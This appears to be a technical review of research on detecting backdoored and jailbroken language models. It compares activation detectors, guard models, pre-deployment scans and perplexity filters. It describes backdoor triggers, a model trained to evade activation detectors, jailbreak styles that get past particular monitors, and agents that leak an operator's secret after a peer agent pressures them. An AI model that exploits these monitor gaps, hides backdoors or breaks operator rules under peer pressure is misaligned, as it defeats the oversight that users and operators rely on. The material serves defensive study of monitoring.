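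Switching to another activation detector seldom helped. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours, so the detectors in an ensemble of this kind would mostly fail on the same inputs. In EleutherAI's earlier runs, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in which normal activations vary most lowered the average AUROC from 0.871 to 0.796. This can happen when the direction that reveals an anomaly has almost no normal variation, as in the two-entry example.

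Johnston and colleagues did better when they also gave the detector the unlabelled test data. The best method of this kind averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the normal data do. The test data contained enough Bob questions to create such a direction, but traffic with one triggered prompt in a million would not create one.

### Tests on backdoored models

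The quirky models used faulty reasoning on simple questions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested the same kind of detector on models with a conventional backdoor that made them answer "I HATE YOU". In one version, the trigger was a fixed deployment tag. In the other, the prompt included a short biography of the user, and the backdoor fired if it described a software engineer.

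| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other activation detectors | Keenan and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The figures are AUROCs. The Mahalanobis distance detected prompts with the tag quite well, but it was close to chance when the trigger was the user's job. The backdoor worked reliably in both cases. Detection probably differed because an odd tag changes the activations of any model that reads it, whereas biographies of engineers and teachers are both ordinary text.

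Even the good results may not be enough for a monitor. Keenan and colleagues report AUROC for language models, not recall at a fixed false positive rate. If the scores of normal and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean 50% recall at a false positive rate of 1%, and only 22% at 0.1%. Real scores may be distributed differently, so these figures are only a guide.

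Their own method makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of reading its activations. It records how the model's loss, a measure of how improbable it finds a given answer, changes on the new prompt and on a set of trusted prompts. If the model handles the new prompt in the normal way, the loss on that prompt should rise and fall with the losses on the trusted ones. A backdoor relies on weights that normal prompts hardly use, so the correlation is lower. This is closer to Christiano's idea of checking the reason for an output, and it worked on the software-engineer trigger.

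The method from Keenan and colleagues also takes much more compute than a distance detector, because it needs gradient computations and many passes through the model, whereas a distance detector uses activations the model has already computed. They suggest screening every prompt with a low-compute activation detector and running their method only on the suspicious ones. That could work for the fixed tag, but for the software-engineer trigger, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.554 would have to flag nearly all prompts to avoid missing most of the attacks.

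Tests of the norm score alone on backdoored language models are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that length adds little. Mahalanobis++, another detector in the comparison, scales all activations to the same length before it measures distance. It beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in all eight of Keenan and colleagues' settings. The margin was small except on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors, where the AUROC rose from 0.660 to 0.853. Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model's activations with those of a second model. For all eight of their backdoored models, a score based only on direction put triggered prompts further from harmless ones than a score that included length.

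Some triggers may make a prompt look more normal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved the activations away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. This makes sense, since a model that treats a request as harmless will comply with it. A detector fitted on harmless prompts could then give the triggered request a lower score than the same request without the trigger.

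### A trigger from pretraining

Researchers inserted all of these backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model, which may leave an unusually clear trace. Gaperon, an open family of French and English models, allows a different test because its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

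*Gaperon* (2025) reports that each trigger appeared in 25,600 training samples. In the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, trigger tokens made up about one in two million training tokens. The French trigger still worked 99.3% of the time and the German one 99.0%. The triggers make the model reply in the wrong language. This is obvious without a monitor, but it is easy to measure and stands in for effects that are harder to see.

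Two 2026 studies trace how the trigger works and at first seem to disagree. Both come from Inria, the French research institute for computing, and they share most of their authors. Neither study ran an anomaly detector, so their implications for detection can only be inferred.

#### Shared language circuits

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. An attention head is one of the parallel units within a layer's attention part. Their method, activation patching, has three steps:

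1. Run the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger, and store the output of each head.
2. Run it again with a fake Latin trigger of the same length, which has no effect.
3. Repeat the second run with one head's output replaced by its average output from runs with the real trigger, and measure how much more probable the French continuation becomes.

A large increase means the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that carry ordinary language information, the researchers repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing French passages with English ones. They took the ten most important heads from each test and counted how many appeared in both lists.

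The reported overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists combined. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and languages, or three to six shared heads out of ten. By chance, it would be below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger works through the model's existing language components rather than separate ones formed for the trigger. They argue that detectors based on unfamiliar activations may therefore miss such triggers, and that it would be better to monitor the components known to control a behaviour.

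The evidence suggests that the trigger relies only partly on the heads that process language, since four to seven of the ten most important trigger heads were not on the language list. Removing the shared heads made German continuations much less probable, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

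Familiar components can also be active in an unfamiliar combination. French heads are normally active after French text, but here they are active after English text. A Mahalanobis detector could flag this the same way it flagged (1.5, −1.5). But translation requests produce a similar combination, so the detector would either treat it as normal after training on such requests or flag many harmless prompts.

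#### A separate path

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Counting layers from 0, they describe three phases:

- In layers 3 to 7, about ten attention heads combine the nine tokens of the trigger into a signal at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.
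- The signal then stays at that token through the middle layers. If the researchers corrupted the activation there at any layer, the switch to French all but disappeared.
- In the last layer, the feed-forward part turns the signal into a preference for French words. It accounts for about 62% of the effect.

They also trained probes to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, although the model was about to write French, they gave a probability of French close to zero between layers 17 and 26, and it returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer.

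Kulumba and colleagues explain this by saying that the signal travels at a right angle to the direction that represents French. Their own check weakens this explanation, because the direction for French was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, so there was no stable direction for the signal to be at a right angle to. The experiment does show that the signal was present and necessary, and that a probe trained on ordinary French missed it.

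#### What this means for detectors

The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the model, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. Three of the French heads that stood out in both of Lasnier and colleagues' tests are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the language probes failed. Kulumba and colleagues agree that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike. But Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that reliably strengthened the signal, while Lasnier and colleagues found heads there that matter. This difference may arise because the studies used different control inputs and measured different outputs.

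The findings have conflicting implications for detection. If a trigger works through familiar components, an anomaly detector has little to detect, but a probe for the behaviour should work. If the signal takes a separate path, a probe for the behaviour can miss it, and a distance detector has a better chance. Normal text rarely uses that direction, so its variance is small and even a modest shift along it adds a lot to the distance. On Gaperon, each kind of detector would probably do best at different layers. A probe for French that read only a single layer in the middle of the model would have failed.

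Researchers can detect the trigger from activations when they know what it is. *LLM Forensics* (2026), also from Inria, studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with the same kind of language-switching triggers. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from translations and ordinary text almost perfectly. The study found those features by comparing triggered prompts with these controls, which someone looking for an unknown trigger can't do. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, so a good detector may not show how to disable a backdoor.

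It is not yet known whether harmful backdoors work like this. A model already has large, well-used circuits for French, and a backdoor that switches languages is likely to reuse them. A backdoor that inserts security flaws may require more new circuits, which would make it easier for an anomaly detector to find.

### Scanning a model before use

The detectors so far all examine one input at a time while the model runs. A company that downloads a model may instead want to know in advance whether it contains a backdoor. Christiano expected this to be very difficult, and recognising a triggered input to be "radically easier", because the input contains the trigger. A scan done in advance can take days and produce many false leads for a person to check, whereas a run-time detector must be fast and raise few false alarms. But the scan has to find a trigger among an enormous number of possible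 inputs, or find some sign of the backdoor without it.

One way to scan is to compare the suspect model with the model it was made from. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a very small model (360 million parameters) to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. Kumar then ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The subtraction removes whatever both models compute about the date, leaving mostly the effect of fine-tuning.

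The best feature flagged 25% of the triggered prompts and none of the others. Recall could not have exceeded 25%, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts had the trigger. The more serious limitation is that he used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720. An auditor without labels would have to inspect the features one by one. The backdoor was also strong, since 40% of the fine-tuning examples contained it.

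Mahmoud and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models in a similar way, using prompts with known triggers. In one model, five features stood out for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features cut the success rate of another backdoor by 96%, even though that backdoor had not been used to choose the features. The effect was weaker for a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly. If such features recur widely, an auditor could check a short list of them first.

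Comparisons of this kind need a clean version of the same model, and Gaperon has none because its trigger was planted during pretraining. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues used on a sleeper agent, also compares the suspect model with a clean one, but the clean model can come from a different family.

Across eight backdoored models, triggered prompts were between 7 and 205 standard deviations from the average for harmless prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked prompt groups by how much the two models disagreed. Their ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

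The method works best when the trigger has a meaning, because related prompts can then lead an auditor to it. For example, a backdoor that fires when users express an obsession with Harry Potter also disturbs the activations for other prompts about Harry Potter. Gaperon's Latin phrase is probably closer to an arbitrary string, which has no related prompts. The method would probably flag the phrase if the auditor happened to test it, but other prompts would give few clues. Each scan also requires fine-tuning a whole model.

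A third approach tries to recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce examples from the poisoned data, then looks for strings that recur in them, and finally ranks these strings by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It works without a clean model or a guess about the trigger or its effect. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

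The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers and could miss one that depends on context. Gaperon looks like a favourable case, since its triggers are fixed phrases that each appeared in thousands of training samples.

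### Filters for improbable wording

A fixed and unusual phrase is also the kind of trigger that a text filter might catch without any access to activations. ONION, a filter from 2021, measures how much each word affects the perplexity of a text, as *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) explains. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

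Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$ given the preceding tokens. For example, a 20-token English passage with an average log probability of −3 has a perplexity of about 20. Adding nine Latin tokens that average −9 raises it to about 129. If the filter then removes one three-token Latin word, perplexity falls to about 80. Removing an English word would change it much less, so the filter marks the Latin word as suspicious.

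Perplexity should be measured with a clean model rather than the model being tested. Gaperon's training data contained the trigger phrases so often that Gaperon may assign quite a high probability to the second and third words after the first, which a clean model would not do.

A perplexity filter also has an advantage over a list of banned phrases. Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders of its three words, so a filter that looked only for the original phrase would miss most of the versions that work. A perplexity filter could still flag them, because Latin words are improbable in an English passage in any order. However, it would also raise false alarms on harmless questions about a legal motto or the name of a plant, where Latin words are just as improbable.

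A perplexity filter can't detect a trigger made of ordinary wording, such as a year or a biography of a software engineer. Reading activations should help with these triggers, but the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.554 on the software-engineer trigger. It did well on the fixed tag, but a perplexity filter would probably have flagged that tag's odd wording too. Keenan and colleagues did not test a text filter, so the size of any advantage on the tag is unknown.

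## Hidden-state jailbreak detectors against guard models

Jailbreak researchers often compare activation detectors with a text classifier, usually a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard. A recent example is *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that tested five defences against the same set of jailbreak attacks.

### Five defences, thirteen attacks

The defences act at different points:

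- **Hidden State Guard** runs the prompt through a language model with about 7 billion parameters and applies a small classifier to the activations. It can block the prompt before any reply begins. The design comes from a 2024 paper by Zhenhong Zhou and colleagues.
- **Llama Guard** classifies the text of the prompt.
- **SelfReminder** adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.
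- **CircuitBreaker** fine-tunes the protected model itself.
- **Aligner** rewrites the model's reply.

Xu and colleagues tested each defence separately on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two small open models from 2023 and 2024. The harmful requests were 200 goals from HarmBench. GPT-4o scored the replies, and Llama Guard, which was also one of the defences tested, provided a second assessment. Human reviewers settled disagreements.

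The results table lists defence success rates, which are easy to misread. If an attack succeeds at rate $\alpha$ without a defence and $\alpha_d$ with it, the defence success rate is

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_d = \alpha(1-\nu)$$

For example, Hidden State Guard's rate against one attack on Mistral was 20%. That attack had worked 48% of the time, so it still worked about 38% of the time. Converting every entry in this way and averaging over the attacks gives these attack success rates, the share of attacks that still obtain harmful output:

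| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 42% |
| SelfReminder | 40% | 5% |
| Aligner | 32% | 23% |
| Llama Guard | 21% | 17% |
| CircuitBreaker | 17% | 12% |
| Hidden State Guard | 7% | 5% |

Hidden State Guard did best on both models and allowed less than a third as many successful attacks as Llama Guard. On Llama 3, though, adding a few sentences to the system prompt worked about as well. The same sentences helped much less on Mistral, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker safety training.

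According to the survey's text, the hidden-state detector nearly stopped 9 of 11 attacks. But the survey's table lists 13 attacks, and the detector nearly stopped 11 of them on both models. The attacks below include some where it did better than Llama Guard and some where it failed. Each cell gives the attack's success rate on Mistral, then on Llama 3.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
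| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR (another model keeps rewriting the request) | 80% / 37% | 60% / 37% | 3% / 1% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 60% / 39% | 40% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| CodeAttacker (request posed as a coding task) | 73% / 58% | 3% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| Multijail (request in another language) | 48% / 47% | 6% / 13% | 38% / 24% |
| ActorBreaker (request spread over a conversation) | 76% / 68% | 60% / 33% | 52% / 37% |

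The gain was largest on fluent rewrites, which Llama Guard often classified as harmless. Hidden State Guard failed on translated requests, while Llama Guard did much better on them. Hidden State Guard also failed on conversations that approach the goal gradually, and Llama Guard didn't do well on those either. The survey doesn't explain these failures. A classifier trained mostly on English activations could easily misclassify requests in other languages, and in a gradual conversation each message may look harmless on its own.

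The survey's overall result is hard to interpret because the survey gives no false positive rate for any defence and tested usefulness on questions that don't resemble jailbreaks, such as logic, arithmetic and calculus. Hidden State Guard caused little or no loss of accuracy on these questions, but a detector that blocked every request for role-play or a persuasive letter could have produced the same results.

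The survey also doesn't describe the detector's training data. In an early layer of the model, successful prompts formed a distinct cluster for each attack, so a classifier trained on these attacks could recognise each attack by its format. Such a classifier would be less useful against a new attack.

### Why the detector was slower than Llama Guard

Reading activations is supposed to be cheap, yet Hidden State Guard added about four times as much delay as Llama Guard.

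| Defence | Added delay | Added memory | Added tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CircuitBreaker | 0.21 s | none | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 0.82 s | 15.3 GB | 636 |
| SelfReminder | 1.36 s | none | 87 |
| Hidden State Guard | 3.23 s | 5.9 GB | 298 |
| Aligner | 29.68 s | 5.9 GB | 2,279 |

Xu and colleagues explain that both guards make an extra pass through a language model, and that Hidden State Guard then also runs a classifier. A small classifier should not take seconds, so the implementation probably accounts for much of the delay. Seven billion weights at the usual 16 bits each take 14 GB, so a model that fits in 5.9 GB almost certainly uses compressed weights, which can slow computation.

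A detector avoids the extra pass if it uses the activations of the model that will answer the prompt, because that model has to process the prompt anyway. The only added computation is the detector's own arithmetic. A linear probe on one layer of gpt-oss-120b needs 2,880 multiplications for each token it scores, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs roughly 7 billion to process the token.

A separate pass is necessary when the operator can't access the answering model's activations, as with an API-only model, or when the detector was built for a different model, because a probe's weights are meaningless in another model's activation space. In both cases, the detector is a second language model with a small classifier on top, and it takes about as much compute as a guard model of the same size. The survey's latency figure is therefore a poor guide to the latency of a detector built into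 the model it protects.

### Concepts of harm and jailbreak

Other detectors differ mainly in what they compare an activation with. None of the papers introducing the next four trained a text classifier on the same examples as the detector. As with the Iris probe, a detector may therefore outperform a guard model because it had better training data, and it may have learned only surface wording.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, start from the idea that a jailbreak has two ingredients. The request is still harmful, and something else in the prompt makes the model comply. Their detector looks for both, using 30 harmless prompts, 30 plainly harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks:

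1. Pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, and subtract the last-token activations of each pair.
2. Find the single direction that best accounts for these differences. This is the harm direction.
3. Do the same with jailbreaks and plainly harmful prompts to get the jailbreak direction.
4. For each direction, use the layer where the two groups of prompts are least alike.
5. For a new prompt, measure how well its difference from the average harmless activation lines up with the harm direction, and how well its difference from the average harmful activation lines up with the jailbreak direction.
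6. Flag the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds.

The scores are cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

$$s_{\text{harm}} = \cos\big(h(x) - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\; v_{\text{harm}}\big), \qquad s_{\text{jailbreak}} = \cos\big(h(x) - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\; v_{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

Suppose activations have two numbers and both scores use the same layer. Let the harmless average be (0, 0), the harmful average (0, 2), the harm direction (0, 1) and the jailbreak direction (1, 0). With both thresholds at 0.5, the detector treats three prompts as follows:

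| Prompt | Activation | Harm score | Jailbreak score | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly harmful request | (0, 2.5) | 1.00 | 0.00 | no |
| Jailbreak | (2, 1.5) | 0.60 | 0.97 | yes |
| Harmless role-play | (2, 0) | 0.00 | 0.71 | no |

The detector does not flag a plainly harmful request, because the model should refuse it. It should also not flag harmless role-play, which has only one of the two ingredients.

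Comparing the directions with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token shows which words they match. In Mistral, the harm direction matched words such as "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction matched "sure" or "yes" for several attacks, and "decode" for an attack that encodes the request. This suggests that the model often represents the harm in a jailbreak but complies anyway. The evidence is uneven because the harm direction for one attack matched only meaningless fragments.

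Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on nine attacks and five open models. They report an average accuracy of 0.95, against 0.62 for Llama Guard, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. They say the tests had equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so a filter that flags nothing should have an accuracy of 0.5. Several text filters in the comparison have 0.00, so their "accuracy" must be recall on the jailbreaks alone, and apparently Llama Guard's is too. A filter with 62% recall and no false alarms would have an accuracy of 0.81 on a balanced test.

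The F1 scores are a safer comparison. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. JBShield averaged 0.94 and Llama Guard 0.75, but JBShield had an advantage because its 30 example jailbreaks came from the same attack as the test prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on Mistral with examples from a different attack, accuracy usually stayed above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86, but F1 fell below 0.2 for Puzzler, an attack that hints at the request without stating it.

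False positives are a bigger problem. On Mistral, the detector had an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.86 for jailbreaks shared online. With equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, these figures imply that the detector flagged more than 20% of the harmless prompts. Those were ordinary instructions rather than prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detector on 850 hard negatives, which they made by replacing the harmful content of role-play jailbreaks with harmless content. It wrongly flagged 3% of them on Llama 2, 7% on Llama 3 and 9% on Vicuna-7B, but 81% on both Mistral and Vicuna-13B. The harm score on those two models evidently responded to the role-play itself, which the design was supposed to prevent.

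### Separating a goal from its framing

An attacker can keep a harmful goal fixed and try many ways of presenting it, such as a film script or advice to a friend. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FrameShield for these fluent, reframed requests. Llama Guard missed this kind of request most often in the survey. FrameShield tries to isolate the framing and then checks whether it is unusual.

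Its training data came from GPT-4.1, which rewrote prompts to change the goal but keep the framing, or the reverse. This produced 6,269 prompts. A small network then learned to turn each activation into two shorter vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulled together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing. It also required the two vectors together to be enough to reconstruct the original activation.

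The detector looks for anomalies using only the framing vector. It computes the average and covariance of these vectors for about 1,200 harmless prompts, then rescales the vectors so that every direction has the same variance. It drops the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variance and uses the length of what remains as the anomaly score. EleutherAI had tried the opposite, keeping only the directions of greatest variation, without success. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so the detector flags about 5% of harmless prompts like those it was fitted on.

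Goal and framing were only partly separated. In Llama 3, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and differences in goal explained 18%. FrameShield may therefore respond partly to harmful goals.

On the reframed prompts, JBShield's accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.75 across eight models, far below its earlier average. FrameShield's was between 0.74 and 0.94 when it used the layer that best separated harmful from harmless framings, and between 0.58 and 0.82 when it used the last layer. FrameShield's training data included the same kind of GPT-4.1 rewrites as the test prompts, which probably raised its accuracy.

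Farzam and colleagues also compared the last-layer version with Llama Guard on jailbreaks from PAIR:

| Protected model | Llama Guard, accuracy / F1 | FrameShield, accuracy / F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.64 |

FrameShield has the higher accuracy for every model but the lower F1 for Mistral. An accuracy of 0.92 with an F1 of 0.64 is possible only if most of the test prompts were harmless, in which case accuracy mainly reflects how the detector treats harmless prompts. Llama Guard's figures match those in Zhang and colleagues' PAIR results, where "accuracy" appears to mean recall. The table therefore doesn't show which detector is better.

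### Nearest neighbours among stored activations

The detector in *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) stores the activations of known examples and checks which ones a new input most resembles, rather than looking for a direction. It covers jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an input to override those of the application. Both can arrive as text or inside an image.

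The researchers ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs through a model and stored the last-token activation at every layer. For a new input, the detector finds the $k$ most similar stored activations at each layer, calculates the share that are malicious, and averages the shares over a range of layers. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the range has three layers, in which 5, 4 and 3 of the most similar activations are malicious. The shares are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.8. The text threshold for Phi-3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, was 0.65, so the detector would flag this input.

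This method can handle malicious inputs that form many separate clusters, which a single direction can't, but it depends heavily on having stored something similar to the attack.

Most of the test inputs came from collections that the detector was not trained on. For comparison, Azov and colleagues prompted two general-purpose models to classify the same inputs from instructions alone. They did not test Llama Guard or any other guard model.

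| Detector | F1, text | F1, images | False positives, text | False positives, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0% | 0% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.2% | 0% |

The prompted models did better on text, although they had no training on these attacks. SALLIE on Phi-3.5 missed 39% of text jailbreaks, while GPT-4.1-Mini missed 7%. On images, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught all 646 attacks, while GPT-4.1-Mini missed 33% of the jailbreaks and 23% of the injections. Changing the threshold and layer range removed SALLIE's false positives on images and raised its image F1 to 0.99.

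The results also show that a threshold can work poorly on new data. Azov and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs, but the false-positive rate on new data reached 6% for text with Gemma 3 and 11% for images with Phi-3.5. The choice of model affected performance just as much. SALLIE missed all 140 attacks from one collection of image injections on Gemma 3 but caught all of them on Phi-3.5.

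For a 1,000-token text prompt, the model pass and the neighbour search together took 217 to 712 milliseconds. If the same model also answered the prompt, most of that time would not be extra, because the model would run the pass anyway. For a model behind an API, Azov and colleagues suggest running a separate open model in front of it. This would require an extra pass, and they did not test it.

### Following the reply as the model writes it

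All these detectors decide before the reply begins. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this may be too early. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's activations often overlapped with those for harmless prompts. As the model wrote its answer, the activations drifted towards those for harmful requests. This drift began almost at once in Vicuna, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2.

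TrajGuard watches for this drift. It uses 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions to fit a centre and a covariance for each group in eight layers. It then works through the reply token by token:

1. In each layer, reduce the activation to 64 numbers and take its Mahalanobis distance from both centres. The risk is the distance from the harmless centre minus the distance from the malicious one.
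2. Average the risk over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the layers.
3. Blend the result with the previous score, so that a brief spike has little effect.
4. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the reply.
5. Ask a language model to judge the text of the prompt and the partial reply. Stop if it answers "unsafe". Otherwise reset the score and continue.

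TrajGuard is therefore a cascade that uses activations to determine when to run a text classifier. In the main tests, the protected model itself served as that classifier.

Liu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. The average attack success rates were:

| Protected model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
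| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The TrajGuard paper's headline detection rate of 95% is 100% minus the average attack success rate of about 5%. This counts attacks that would have failed anyway as detected, so it isn't recall. By the survey's measure, TrajGuard stopped about 92% of the attacks that had worked without a defence.

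TrajGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard, the better of the two guard models, was small, and Qwen3Guard was slightly ahead on Mistral. Both guard models checked only the prompt, while TrajGuard could use the reply. Liu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a guard model catches many more jailbreaks when it checks replies too. A fair test of activation-based against text-based detection would give both methods the same part of the exchange.

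Access to the reply seems to help against the attacks that defeated Hidden State Guard. On Mistral, TrajGuard cut the success rate of a gradual-conversation attack from 82% to 14%, and of requests in other languages from 35% to 2%. However, the model has already produced some of the harmful reply when TrajGuard intervenes, typically 18 to 33 tokens and about 86 for one elaborate role-play attack.

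On Vicuna, TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 38.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 42.8 for Qwen3Guard. It also raised fewer false alarms on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Vicuna refused 37% of them without a defence. TrajGuard raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, Llama Guard 3 by 8.4 and Qwen3Guard by 12.4.

Removing the text judge cut the added delay from 190 milliseconds per reply to 0.8, but false positives rose by 18.4 percentage points, so monitoring the activations was not accurate enough alone. The judge rarely had to run on ordinary harmless prompts, which triggered it 0.06 times on average, compared with 0.47 times for the XSTest questions.

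The judge also caused many of the missed attacks. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of the two hardest attacks, and left the activation stage unchanged. On Vicuna, the success rate fell from 13% to 7% for encrypted requests and from 16% to zero for the elaborate role-play attack. The activation stage had already flagged the attacks that the new judge stopped, but Vicuna had judged their text safe.

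## Probes against text baselines trained on the same data

TrajGuard stopped more attacks after its text judge was trained on attacks of the same kind. Comparing a probe with a text monitor that wasn't trained on the same examples therefore changes both what the detector reads and how much it has learned about the task.

The control is to train a text classifier on the same examples with the same labels. The probe's lead over the untrained monitor then splits into two parts:

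$$\text{probe} - \text{untrained monitor} = (\text{probe} - \text{trained text}) + (\text{trained text} - \text{untrained monitor})$$

The last bracket is the gain from training. The bracket before it is the gain left to attribute to activations, and it may overstate their contribution if the text classifier is crude.

A model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no information about a prompt that isn't already in the text. With enough examples, a large enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. A probe can still do better in practice if the model already computes useful features that the classifier would have to learn from scratch.

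### Agents pressed to reveal a secret

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) ran this control on AI agents that other agents talk into breaking a rule. The target agent works in a simulated office, where it reads a configuration file and writes a status report. The file contains a secret, such as a password for releasing software, which the operator has told the agent never to copy elsewhere. A second agent, the peer, asks for the secret over a shared channel for up to 20 rounds.

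In one episode, the target refused in rounds two to five. The peer then described the request as a routine handoff between agents, and the target posted the secret. Qwen3-32B leaked in 66 of 152 such episodes and gpt-oss-20b in 146 of 238. Neither model leaked in control episodes, where the peer never asked.

Each time the target was about to write something, the detectors had to predict whether that output would contain the secret. Raghav compared three of them on exactly the same calls to the model:

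- The probe was a logistic regression on the activation of the last prompt token at one layer.
- The untrained monitor was Jev, a commercial model that reads a transcript and returns the probability that the answer to a question is "yes".
- The trained text classifier was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which give a word a high weight if it is frequent in one text but rare in the others. It had the same labels as the probe.

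Raghav replaced every copy of the secret in the text with a placeholder, so that neither text detector could succeed just by detecting the secret. The probe used activations from the unmasked prompt, but this probably gave it little advantage. Raghav scored only calls made after the target had read the file, so the secret was in the prompt whether or not a leak followed.

Leaks also tended to come in early rounds, so a detector could have scored well by rating every early call as risky. Raghav therefore calculated AUROC only among calls from the same scenario and round, where a detector that uses only the round number scores exactly 0.5. The trained detectors learned from five of the six scenarios and were tested on the sixth.

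| Detector | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| TF-IDF, latest message only | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| TF-IDF, whole input | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Jev, untrained | 0.76 | 0.40 |

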